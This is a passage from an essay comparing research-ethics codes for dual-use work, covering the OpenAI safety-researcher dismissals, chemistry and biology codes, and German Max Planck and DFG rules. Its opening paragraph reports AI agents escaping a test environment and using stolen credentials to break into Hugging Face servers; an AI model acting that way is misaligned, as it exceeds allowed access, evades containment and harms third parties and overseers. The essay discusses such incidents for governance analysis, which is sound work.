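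### Confidentiality and the OpenAI dismissals

Rules on confidential information can conflict with a researcher's duty to raise risks, and a case at OpenAI made this conflict public in October 2026. The case followed an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

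On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to three of the company's oversight and advisory groups, including its Safety and Security Committee.

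*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called the conduct a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain publicly what the three researchers had shared or which policy they had broken.

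The researchers described ordinary safety work. Korbak said that OpenAI had blamed his dismissal on how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

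The public evidence does not show who is right. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because sharing information for safety reasons can still break a confidentiality rule. Much depends on what the three researchers had permission to share, which probably only they and OpenAI know. Removing sensitive details shows care, but an employee and an employer can disagree about which details are sensitive.

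Whatever the facts, the case shows a weakness in employee codes. OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach, imposed the penalty and decided how much to explain. ACM members who dispute a decision may at least be heard by people who do not employ them. But an outside code would have been of limited help to the researchers. AAAI permits disclosure to "appropriate authorities", and it is unclear whether these include an evaluator hired by the company.

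The researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, since a careless disclosure about a model's hacking capabilities could help attackers. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an approved evaluator are safe, they will probably say less than the rules allow. Written permission that names the evaluator, the topics and the materials would protect both sides better than a general appeal to trust.

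### The test cases under company rules

None of these company documents would bind the university group that invented the hypothetical training method, unless the group used a company's services and accepted its terms. If a company's researchers had invented the method, a safety framework that tracked hacking skills should lead them to test models trained with it. Norms like Apollo's would have required them to weigh the risks before the first experiment. Microsoft's draft would make Microsoft's models refuse to help attackers, but anyone who read a published description of the method could train a model without that limit.

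Microsoft's draft would stop its models from helping someone design a nerve agent, but it would not cover another firm's specialised molecule generator. Apollo's promise never to train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour might have ruled out the 2022 experiment, because the researchers deliberately steered their system towards toxic compounds. Ruling it out would have prevented some risk but also deprived other scientists of the warning. An exception for small, supervised demonstrations would be reasonable if someone outside the team had to approve it.

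Company rules matter most for the attack that a model found inside a company. No conference was involved until Anthropic told HAWK's designers, so the company's own procedures largely determined who knew about the attack and how long they waited to disclose it. If the attack had worked on a cipher in everyday use, a code of conduct for models might have stopped a customer from exploiting it, but it would not have specified whom the researchers should warn. A researcher who thought the company was waiting too long would also have had to consider what happened to Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

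As a partial remedy for this, Amodei has offered to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, like an employee's, so they can check safety practices and report incidents. An evaluator who did not depend on the company for a salary would have less to lose by raising the alarm. Suleyman also favours telling responsible third parties how capable models are, but he pointed out that companies would first have to find a neutral evaluator, define its role, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

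## Codes against weapons misuse in chemistry and biology

Chemists already have the kind of neutral evaluator that AI companies are still discussing, though only for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that countries first signed in 1993. By 2023, those countries had verifiably destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Biologists have an older treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but no comparable organisation to check that countries comply with it.

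Chemists and biologists have also written codes of conduct that focus narrowly on preventing weapons misuse. Most of these codes still cover much more of a researcher's work than a conference checklist does, and some extend to funding, training and the screening of laboratory visitors.

### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* for chemists began as a German initiative. In 2015, experts from 24 countries compared existing codes at two workshops organised with the OPCW's help, looking for elements that every chemists' code should contain. The guidelines list nine elements for other bodies to build into their own codes. Thirty-seven people endorsed the guidelines by name. Like Rappert, the experts used "code" for everything from oaths to enforceable terms of employment.

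Five of the elements are general, and a chemist could follow most of them without thinking about weapons. Under these elements, chemists should benefit humankind and protect the environment, promote sustainable development, educate others, respect fundamental rights, and exchange information for peaceful purposes.

The other four elements deal more directly with misuse:

- Awareness and engagement: chemists, teachers and policymakers should know that chemicals can serve as weapons or as their precursors. They should work to prevent misuse of "chemicals, scientific knowledge, tools and technologies".
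- Safety and security: chemists should maintain a strong culture of both.
- Accountability: chemists should protect chemicals, equipment and facilities against theft and diversion, and report any misuse to the relevant authorities.
- Oversight: supervisors should make sure that the people under them do not use chemicals, equipment or facilities for harmful purposes.

The guidelines define a chemistry practitioner as "anyone trained in chemistry as well as others dealing with or handling chemicals". This includes a warehouse worker who handles chemicals but has never joined a professional society, and a trained chemist who now only writes software. In the 2022 experiment with toxic molecules, any chemist on the team would have had a duty to work against misuse of the molecule generator, because the guidelines mention tools as well as chemicals. The duty would not have applied to a programmer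 working with them who had no chemistry training and never handled chemicals.

The OPCW cannot discipline any of these people. The guidelines depend on societies, universities and companies to adopt the elements and decide what happens to someone who ignores them.

### Whether a code must name the harm

*The Hague Ethical Guidelines* state that a code "need not mention chemical weapons" or the Chemical Weapons Convention to support the treaty's basic goals. A newer OPCW leaflet with the same title explains that a code can advance those goals through principles of peace, safety and accountability. Each sector can then choose language that fits its own work.

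This seems to weaken the complaint that the ACM, AAAI and IEEE codes never mention weapons or dual use. If chemists' codes can leave out the worst misuse of chemistry, computing codes can presumably leave out the worst misuse of computing.

But the concession depends on the treaty. A chemist whose code doesn't mention weapons still works under a ban that 193 countries have accepted, and can look up what it prohibits. An AI researcher who reads that the results of their efforts should be "used in socially responsible ways" has no such text to consult for most kinds of misuse. The drafters also claimed only that a code can support the treaty without mentioning weapons, which is a much weaker claim than that chemists can learn from such a code what to do.

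The Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, drafted a year later, shows what can happen when a code does not specify the harm it is meant to prevent. According to OPCW (2016), 30 scientists from 18 countries wrote it at a workshop in Kuala Lumpur organised by the American Chemical Society and funded by the US State Department. It was the first international code based on the Hague elements. Kabrena Rodda, who co-organised the work, said it could be adapted to local conditions while "still addressing each of the key elements".

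The American Chemical Society's *Global Chemists' Code of Ethics* covers the environment, research, publishing, safety and security, but leaves out the duty to report misuse. It uses the phrase "dual use" only once, to describe chemicals and facilities that need protection, and does not apply it to research findings. Professionals must "assess information intended for release prior to dissemination", but the code does not specify what they should look for. The sentence before this requirement concerns peaceful uses of science, which suggests they should look for potential misuse. But the previous paragraph concerns plagiarism and errors, so a chemist could equally read the requirement as an instruction to check for mistakes.

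The drafters could have kept the reporting duty without mentioning weapons, so the decision not to mention them does not explain why the duty is missing. But it makes the missing duty harder to notice, because readers who have not been told about the danger won't look for a duty to report it.

The society seems to have seen a need for more explanation. Its *Global Chemists' Code of Ethics Guide for Use by Academia* (2016) opens with dual use and gives scientists two lasting challenges. The first is to stay aware of the dual-use potential of their own work. The second, a larger duty than anything in the code itself, is to take responsibility for the dual-use research of concern that they and their colleagues conduct.

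So the harm has to be named somewhere researchers will see it, but that can be in a treaty, a guide or a compulsory course instead of the code. For AI, this supports keeping principles in a code and examples in an annex, as long as the annex is actually written.

### From five principles to a Dutch code

Biologists began working on codes earlier. In 2005 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention met twice to discuss codes of conduct for scientists. The University of Bradford's *Lecture No 9* (2024) records that more than 280 scientific and other experts attended one of the meetings and discussed, among other issues, whether a single code could suit everyone.

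In November 2005, the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, offered five principles for writing codes of conduct: awareness, safety and security, education and information, accountability, and oversight (IAP, 2005). Sixty-eight academies had endorsed them by 2008.

Under the first principle, scientists must consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse". Researchers therefore cannot use their good intentions as an excuse, which people who develop general methods are especially likely to do.

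The same principle requires scientists to refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind". Hardly any research fits that description; even the American plan for a more potent anthrax bacterium had an official purpose.

The Dutch education ministry then asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) for a national code, which the academy delivered in October 2007. *Development of a Code of Conduct on Biosecurity* (Government of the Netherlands, 2008) describes the process. The academy first listed the existing codes and laws and asked whether another code would add anything, then set up a focus group of researchers and policymakers. Most members knew about biosafety, which is mainly about preventing accidents, but intentional misuse was new to them.

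The Dutch code addresses seven groups: researchers, their employers, teachers, funders, professional associations, companies that store or ship biological materials, and the editors and publishers of scientific work. Its ten rules cover a project from start to finish. Researchers and funders should screen a project for dual use when somebody applies for funding and again while it is running. If they find a problem, they should weigh the expected results against the risks. Later rules cover publication, reporting, secure e-mail, and checks on staff, visitors and couriers.

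An inspector could check compliance with the screening rule by asking a laboratory when it last did a screening, but the rules contain no penalty for a laboratory that has never done one. The government described the code mainly as a way to raise awareness.

The government also called it an illusion to think that a code could prevent abuse in all circumstances, and quoted a remark from an American workshop that a code "can make good people better" but would probably have very little effect on malicious ones. This objection is less damaging to dual-use codes, because the scientist whose paper helps a poisoner usually means no harm, and a code can still affect what that scientist publishes.

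A hard case came four years later, in November 2011, when Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science* on changing the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could infect mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had sent similar work to *Nature*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) describes what followed. The editors asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in their animal experiments, but kept it up for a year. After hearing from the authors, the board recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and Fouchier's after more review and revision.

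The Dutch government treated the data as subject to export controls, and Fouchier and others objected that this restricted academic freedom. So the outcome depended mainly on two journals, an American advisory board and a trade law, even though the Dutch code had a rule about this kind of publication. KNAW's *Improving biosecurity* (2013) concluded that the debate had made it necessary to seriously consider further measures.

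Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, complained that the flu researchers had decided on their own when to end the pause, without input from governments or funders.

The code is still in use. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam refers its researchers to the Dutch government's Biosecurity Office, which offers the code and an online "quickscan" for spotting dual-use aspects of a project. Researchers can use the scan to follow the code's rule on screening.

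### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, the most international of the biologists' texts, grew out of a paper that China and Pakistan submitted to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the academies' network, by then called the InterAcademy Partnership, reworked it into ten guidelines. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes close liaison with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. The State Department also supported the American side of the project, according to the Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*.

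Zhang (2021), in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the UN to circulate the guidelines. They cover ethical standards, laws, responsible conduct, research participants, management of the research process, training, dissemination, public engagement, institutions and international cooperation. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider biosecurity "at all stages of scientific research", including project design. Scientists and journals should balance the benefits of publication against the potential harm.

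Under the ninth guideline, institutions, including funders and regulators, should set up ways to monitor, assess and reduce risks in research and its dissemination, and should train their scientists. None of the computing societies' codes places comparable duties on employers or funders. Such duties matter because a doctoral student can't do much about dual use if the university has nobody to ask.

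The guidelines are less demanding in other respects. They don't require scientists to report a colleague or abandon a project. The third guideline states that "measures should be taken" to prevent misuse but doesn't specify who should take them. Scientists from 21 countries discussed the text, and demanding duties were probably the hardest to agree on.

The drafters hoped to repeat the chemists' success. An appeal that the InterAcademy Partnership posted in 2022 attributed the influence of the Hague guidelines partly to the OPCW's support. Biology has no equivalent body, so the appeal called on the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the Tianjin guidelines. China and Pakistan (2022) had made the same request that April.

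Four years later, diplomats are still debating how to word their support for the guidelines. In October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that members "welcome" them as "one of the useful models" for voluntary use. It also encouraged countries to develop or update voluntary codes for their own professionals. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group did not adopt the report at its December session.

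By August 2026, the wording had weakened to "acknowledge". According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran preferred "take note". China replied that earlier text had used "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The group works by consensus, so one country can block any of these options. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questioned whether the progress in August was enough for the group to finish on time.

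The State Department helped produce these ten guidelines, so the United States may object more to who is promoting them than to what they require. In 2021, Wang described them in the *South China Morning Post* as part of China's effort to play a bigger role in biosecurity amid tension with the United States over the origins of Covid-19.

A university can adopt the guidelines regardless of what diplomats decide. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization has incorporated them into its guidance on responsible life science. But if two rival governments can't agree to acknowledge a voluntary text on biological weapons, which both have banned, agreement on a government-backed code for military uses of AI would probably be even harder to reach.

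### Where the codes disagree

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) compares eight codes and guidance documents on the misuse of biology, published between 2005 and 2015. Many share the principle that scientists must prevent or minimise harm from their results, including harm caused by malevolent users. They also propose similar rules, such as assessing projects routinely, changing them to reduce risk, protecting sensitive data and training others. They disagree about rules that would require researchers to give something up.

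| Text | Altering publication | Giving up research | Reporting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterAcademy Panel, 2005 | No specific rule | Refuse if consequences are only harmful | Raise concerns about violations of the weapons ban |
| Dutch code, 2007 | Reduce the risk that publication aids misuse | Weigh results against risks | Report any finding or suspicion of misuse |
| Hague guidelines, 2015 | No rule on withholding | No explicit duty | Report any misuse to the authorities |
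| Global Chemists' Code, 2016 | Assess information before release | No explicit duty | No duty |
| Tianjin guidelines, 2021 | Balance benefits and harm | Manage risks, with no duty to stop | No duty |

Oeschger and Jenal contrast two positions on publication. The Dutch academy and Germany's Max Planck Society accept that scientists may sometimes have to change what they communicate, while the German Research Foundation (DFG) stresses that science needs unrestricted communication. The bird flu papers give each side some support. The American board thought the studies were unlikely to be misused immediately and might help health authorities watch for dangerous strains, so withholding them would also have had a drawback. But nobody can take back a published method. The two positions can be combined if scientists publish openly by default and have to justify any exception, and the Dutch rule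 is compatible with that.

Giving up lawful research is more contentious. Of the eight documents, only the Max Planck rules include the possibility of abandoning legal work because its risks are disproportionate. The Dutch rule on weighing results against risks seems to imply that scientists will sometimes stop, since weighing would otherwise have little point. But it leaves this unstated, so a researcher under pressure to finish a project could weigh the risks, write down the result and carry on.

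The codes that require reporting set very different thresholds. The InterAcademy Panel's principle applies only when a scientist knows of activities that violate the weapons convention or international customary law. That would cover a secret weapons programme but not a colleague who ignores an obvious danger. The Dutch code requires scientists to report even a suspicion of misuse, which will sometimes harm an innocent colleague. It also directs organisations to take whistleblowers seriously and make sure they do not suffer for reporting. Whoever was right in that dispute, the dismissals at OpenAI show why the two rules belong together, because researchers who must report misuse but have no protection are likely to keep quiet.

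### The Swiss attempt to write a code

After the bird flu controversy, the Swiss Academy of Sciences set out to write a code with broad support among life scientists, but it published a brochure instead. Oeschger and Jenal, who ran the project, explain why.

The organisers held three structured discussions and a panel with 46 scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. Twenty-eight were senior scientists, twelve were postdocs or graduate students, four were research support staff and two worked outside academia. About a quarter studied viruses or bacteria. The organisers also included scientists from other fields, such as neuroscience, plant biology and drug research, because they believed that almost any work with biological material could be misused.

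Awareness of dual use depended heavily on the field. People who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some in synthetic biology, said they already considered biosecurity when they designed experiments and often discussed it with colleagues. Elsewhere, participants thought awareness was low, even among biosafety officers and institute managers. Graduate students said misuse had not come up in their education, though some had taken courses on scientific integrity and biosafety. Only one institute had specific guidelines on responsible behaviour. The amateur "do-it-yourself" biologists who joined some sessions had a code of ethics.

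Most participants considered the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They argued that powerful tools had been available for years and that research had led to only one large-scale misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001. They added that a terrorist could find natural pathogens more easily than make new ones. Some worried more about secret state programmes. One participant had been involved in a case of suspected misuse, and another had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk.

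The organisers then showed the participants what existing codes contained. Most doubted that a code would be useful, and many disliked the restrictive and negative tone. Some wanted a statement of basic values to help researchers reflect, while others wanted more concrete rules, though they conceded that rules for all life scientists would be hard to write and that individual institutes would probably have to write their own. Many also asked how anyone could enforce a code. Some suggested replacing it with a single sentence in the style of the Hippocratic Oath, committing scientists to the good of society.

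Participants almost unanimously preferred open discussion and education. A few thought this would not be enough, because scientists compete for grants and gain nothing by volunteering doubts about their own projects. They proposed that funders pay extra for projects that examine biosecurity. The academy published its brochure in 2017 in three national languages and English. It covers six issues to consider when designing, conducting and communicating research, with examples from real projects.

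Forty-six volunteers can't represent Swiss biology, and they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues were. That bias makes their doubts about a code more telling, because they were willing to spend time discussing one. The low awareness elsewhere is their own estimate, not a measurement.

The participants were convinced that scientists are the best judges of misuse and that national regulation would therefore be of little use, yet they also said that most scientists outside a few fields rarely thought about misuse. Expertise in a technique doesn't help much if the expert never asks how someone might abuse it. As the participants said, this strengthens the case for education. It is also a reason for the routine screening in the Dutch code, which requires everyone to consider possible misuse.

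Some organisations found a code workable on a smaller scale. After the project ended, the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's federal institute for nuclear, biological and chemical protection, issued a dual-use code for its own employees. A single laboratory can write specific rules and enforce them, which avoids two of the participants' main complaints.

### What AI lacks, and where the comparison holds

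A biologist can usually tell whether a weapon is prohibited. The biological weapons treaty, which has 189 member states, determines what is banned by its purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains this "general purpose criterion", under which everything relevant to the treaty is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities. The ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. It would also cover one designed with AI, a possibility the Working Group's chair raised in August 2026 after reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses.

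AI has no ban of similar breadth. Many governments break into foreign computer networks, and armies use AI openly, so people writing a code can't point to a misuse that every country has renounced. They would have to decide which uses are wrong, and the dispute over "Avoid harm" at ACM shows how difficult that is.

Biologists also have lists of dangerous agents and experiments. US law restricts who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. In 2004 an influential US report, usually called the Fink report, named seven classes of experiment that deserve special care, and the biosecurity board later listed seven similar kinds of result. A researcher can compare a project with such a list in a few minutes. The nearest equivalent in AI is the set of high-risk capabilities that a company tracks under its safety framework, but each company chooses its own set, and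 university groups have none.

In the Swiss discussions, people who worked with dangerous pathogens thought about misuse, while those in other fields mostly assumed that it did not concern them. AI researchers who work on general methods are like the second group, and a list of dangerous applications could reinforce their belief that they have nothing to consider.

Several rules in the chemists' and biologists' codes also concern things that people can lock up, such as reagents, equipment and samples, whereas an attack on a cipher is only information. Anthropic's attack on HAWK needed no laboratory, and anyone who reads the published method can repeat it. But a company can guard the model that found the attack. The Dutch rules on screening people who have access to dangerous materials and on securing messages and stored data would make good sense for an unreleased model.

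The comparison holds best for knowledge, because biologists can't physically secure that either. In the bird flu dispute, the argument over publication was about what other people could learn from the papers, and the inventors of the hypothetical training method would face the same question. The Dutch code would have them screen the project when they applied for funding and again during the work, instead of waiting for a conference to ask. They might then test for hacking skills before anyone outside read the method. A funder requiring this would still have to specify which skills to test for, as the Fink report did for pathogens.

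None of these codes would have applied to that group, because its members were not biologists or chemists. The Dutch code is for people in the life sciences, and the Tianjin guidelines concern biological research. If someone later used the new method to train a model on viral genomes, the biologists on that project would have duties under both texts, but the inventors of the method would not.

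## One code for every discipline in German research organisations

The inventors of the training method would have had such duties at a Max Planck institute, whatever their discipline. The Max Planck Society runs publicly funded institutes across the sciences and humanities, and in 2010 it adopted rules on the misuse of research for all of them. Its predecessor, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, did research that served Nazi crimes. The Max Planck Society sees this history as a reason to think early about how others might misuse its results.

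In the current edition of the rules, the Max Planck Society (2017) gives examples from many fields. Research on stopping computer viruses can help people spread them. Psychological findings can make interrogation and torture more effective, and even a legal opinion can help a state infringe human rights. The society concludes that most areas of research carry some risk of misuse, including basic research, whose results are often unforeseeable.

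The usual German term for such work is "security-relevant research", meaning research in any discipline whose results others could misuse to cause serious harm. People also use the term for research that strengthens national security. Stifterverband's *Innovation durch Sicherheit, Innovation für Sicherheit* (2026), a policy paper on defence and innovation, uses it in that sense. "Research security" mostly means protecting research from espionage and foreign interference, which does not prevent a laboratory from publishing dangerous results.

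### What the Max Planck rules require

The rules apply to everyone who works at a Max Planck institute or uses the society's resources elsewhere, including doctoral students, guests and non-scientific staff. Researchers should also follow them in outside work, such as advising a company or editing a journal. A director who consults for an AI start-up should therefore still follow the rules, but they don't apply to the start-up itself.

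Before starting a potentially risky project, researchers should assess the dangers to human dignity, life, welfare, the environment and other values the constitution protects. They have to consider what other people might do with the results as well as what could go wrong in their own laboratory. This may involve finding out more about a client or partner.

They should then reduce the risks as far as possible and check them again during the project. They might tighten IT security, choose staff for their reliability, or keep some results confidential. In individual cases, the society even advises avoiding partners or staff from certain states. This measure needs particular care, because a scientist's nationality is weak evidence of what they will do.

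Researchers should think about the consequences of publication before a project begins, when they can still change its design. The danger is greatest if others could use the results to cause harm without further knowledge or costly development. Researchers may then delay the paper, leave out the parts most open to misuse, or share those parts only with selected people. Publishing nothing is a last resort for extraordinary cases, and possibly only for a limited period. The society considers research incompatible with its identity if it is clear from the outset that the work must stay completely secret indefinitely. Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite approach and starts its projects at the highest level of secrecy.

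If the risks are disproportionate or nobody can contain them, a researcher may have to give up a project that is perfectly legal. The society lists several things to weigh:

- how much harm the results could do, and how likely it is
- whether someone could use them directly or would first need complex development
- whether anyone could control their use
- who the partners, customers and funders are

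Research on countering a danger may be acceptable if others are already doing the dangerous work without proper safeguards or for harmful purposes. This allowance is sensible but easy to apply too broadly. The American plan to develop a more potent anthrax bacterium had much the same justification.

Researchers should also document serious risks, the benefits they weighed against those risks, and the precautions they took. Before the work begins, they should inform the society's ethics committee for security-relevant research or the responsible vice-president. They should also mention the risks when they apply for funding. An institute can easily check whether this record exists.

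All these measures must be feasible and proportionate and not unduly hinder research. The rules are not enforceable national law, and much of their language is advisory.

### How a layered code works

The Max Planck rules allow other institutions to write codes for particular areas of research. These codes may "supplement and more precisely define" the general rules, but they must conform to the general principles and must not infringe the constitutional freedom of research. The law takes precedence over all these rules and codes.

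This arrangement can be called a layered code, in which a general code imposes duties on all research and specific codes add detail where a field needs it. The society's examples of specific codes include the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research, the German Research Foundation's code on dangerous microbes and toxins, and the Dutch biosecurity code.

The general principles apply by default, so researchers who develop a new kind of method that no specific code covers still have to assess its risks. A specific code can then add what the general duty lacks, such as a list of dangerous experiments or instructions on whom to warn. It can be updated without changing the general principles.

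Specific codes must also conform to the general principles. On a natural reading, this means they can add to the general duties but can't cancel them. A Max Planck researcher who used the NeurIPS exemption for generic training algorithms when filling in the conference checklist would therefore still have to analyse the risks.

A layered code is more complicated than a single one, because researchers need to know which texts apply to them and somebody has to decide whether two of them conflict. The general layer is also much less useful in a field that has no specific code. The specific codes that the society cited in 2017 all concerned medicine or biology. AI researchers had the general duties and an example about computer viruses, but little guidance on how to apply those duties to a training method.

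### The Max Planck guidance on AI

The Max Planck Society's Senate, one of its governing bodies, approved guidance for AI researchers, *Verantwortungsvolle Erforschung und Entwicklung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), on 22 November 2024. The guidance is partly a response to the European AI Act, which exempts AI systems that researchers develop solely for scientific purposes. The society notes that such research should still meet ethical and professional standards.

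Much of the guidance explains how existing Max Planck rules cover familiar principles of AI ethics, such as safety, transparency and protection against discrimination. It also adds two risks for researchers to include in their analysis. The first is the loss of human oversight, which is people's ability to intervene in a system and correct it. Monitoring and emergency shutdown functions can reduce this risk. The second is damage to human autonomy, which occurs when a system deceives, coerces or unjustifiably manipulates people. Both risks can arise without misuse by others, although a fraudster could exploit a manipulative chatbot.

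The most useful passage for dual use, on general methods, says that researchers should continuously assess the possible harm from their work because AI systems can act autonomously, learn, and work in many different settings. Continuous assessment suits harms that affect the whole field much better than the NeurIPS exemption does.

The German and English versions differ slightly. Under the German wording, researchers should assess possible negative effects, while under the English wording they should assess whether their work "could reasonably cause significant harm". A group whose paper makes deepfakes a little more convincing would have something to assess under the German wording but could plausibly decide that the English wording did not apply.

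The society also recognises that disclosing methods in detail can make misuse easier. If transparency and safety conflict, safety should come first, and researchers can adapt what they communicate or restrict access to some components. This is firmer than the 2017 rules, which give weight to both security and open publication but do not generally rank one above the other.

However, the guidance doesn't identify any dangerous abilities to test for, such as breaking into computers or designing toxic molecules. Its discussion of security covers protecting an AI system and its data from attackers, but not protecting other people from attackers who use the system. It is therefore rather general for a layer that is supposed to be specific. A researcher could learn from it that it's important to ask whether a new training method is dangerous, but not how to find out.

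The Senate decided to review the document every five years. That is reasonable for principles but would be far too slow for a list of dangerous abilities, which would need a separate annex.

The guidance is not strictly binding on researchers. It supplements existing rules and contains no penalties of its own. Researchers have the main responsibility for setting the ethical limits of their work, because they know it best. They can ask their institute's management, the society's Ethics Council or the committee for security-relevant research for help. The committee judges whether a project fits the society's rules and recommends changes.

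### From one society to a national system

The bird flu papers led to a long debate in Germany about whether to regulate such research by law. In an interview for Dreyer's *Militärforschung* (2026), Britta Siegmund, a vice-president of the German Research Foundation (DFG), recalls that scientists argued for regulating themselves. In 2014 the DFG, Germany's largest research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, adapted the Max Planck rules for research organisations generally.

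The 2022 revision of DFG and Leopoldina's *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* keeps the sequence from risk analysis to giving up research as a last resort. It also mentions a moratorium, after which a very risky project might go ahead. The two organisations ask universities and institutes to adapt the recommendations to their own needs and add codes for particular subjects where necessary. Each institution should train its staff, write ethics rules and set up a committee for the ethics of security-relevant research (KEF in German).

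The recommendations reserve "of concern" for a narrower group of projects, those that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that third parties could misuse directly to do considerable harm. The definition resembles the American biosecurity board's, but it covers every discipline and a wider range of harms, including those to freedom, property and peaceful coexistence. Research that could be misused for mass surveillance could therefore qualify, as well as research that could be misused to make a weapon.

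In 2015 the DFG and the Leopoldina created a Joint Committee to promote the local committees and help them share experience. They have since extended its mandate to 2030, according to DFG and Leopoldina's *Security-relevant research in times of geopolitical polarisation* (2024). Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* lists a virologist, a chemist, a legal scholar, a peace researcher and the machine learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg among the committee's members.

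Such a mixture is useful when a danger comes from combining fields, as with the toxic molecules. A national committee might also notice a trend that no local one would see. If the twenty groups improving deepfakes worked at twenty German universities, each local committee would see at most one harmless-looking project. The Joint Committee follows developments across research, so it could in principle warn all twenty universities, although its main job is to advise rather than add up the effects of individual papers.

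Local cases usually depend on the lead researcher, who can submit a project that seems dangerous and ask for advice. An institution deciding whether to support a project can also consult its committee. Siegmund says the committees protect scientists, presumably because someone who has asked for advice can answer later accusations more easily.

### Many committees, few cases

In the Joint Committee's fifth report, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024) counted at least 122 local ethics committees or comparable bodies, which together advised more than 300 research institutions. Between 2016 and 2023, these bodies considered at least 124 cases and gave nine (about 7%) an outright negative vote.

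That is roughly one case per committee in eight years, though many committees were probably less than eight years old. The figures come from the Joint Committee's surveys, so they may miss some cases. They are also out of date, since DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026) announced another report from the committee.

The total combines all disciplines, so it does not show how many cases concerned AI. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert find risks of misuse in almost every field. They treat pathogen research as the model case and discuss generative AI as a source of new risks. The local committees also consider issues that arise across disciplines, including international partnerships, military sponsors, data protection and export controls.

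The low number of cases has two plausible explanations. The Joint Committee considers research of concern a rare exception in universities and institutes. Siegmund stresses the word "directly" in the definition and says that little research meets the definition if it is applied strictly. She adds that some threshold is necessary because anyone with enough imagination can find a security risk in any project.

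The other explanation is that dangerous projects never reach a committee. Siegmund also believes that many lead scientists don't realise the responsibility is theirs. Someone who doesn't know about the duty is unlikely to ask for advice on it. The Swiss biologists' discussions suggested that awareness of dual use can be low outside a few specialities, and a German committee that waits for researchers to come forward would have the same problem. We can't tell from the figures how much each explanation contributes.

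The Joint Committee accepts that uptake is uneven. In many institutions, the work is not yet established or continuous, and committees can lose expertise. Research Professional News' *German academics are still too lax about work with military implications* describes a report in which the two organisations urged scientists to do more to prevent security gaps. The Joint Committee recommends teaching basic ethics in every degree programme, which would reach future researchers before they have a stake in a project.

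The committees may also have less time to consider misuse as other security concerns grow. The presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina have warned against giving them too many new tasks, and want them to concentrate on how others might misuse particular results and methods. The Wissenschaftsrat (2026), Germany's science council, has taken on the service office of a new national platform for research security. The University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety* explains that the platform is meant to protect research activities, collaborations and infrastructure. It could handle some enquiries about foreign partners that would otherwise go to the local committees.

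### Freedom of research and the reach of the rules

Article 5 of the German constitution protects freedom of research, which the state may limit only to protect other constitutional values. A committee with the power to forbid lawful projects would therefore probably face legal objections. The German system largely avoids this problem by making committees advisory. Researchers decide whether to go ahead, even after a negative vote, although an institution can consider the committee's advice when deciding whether to support the project.

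Advice can still burden research. If every laboratory had to document every conceivable misuse, scientists would lose time and some would avoid useful subjects. The DFG and Leopoldina point out that not doing research can be dangerous too, for instance by preventing people from developing protection against a threat. This is a good argument against long forms for harmless projects, but a much weaker one against a short risk analysis, followed by fuller documentation only if the analysis reveals something serious.

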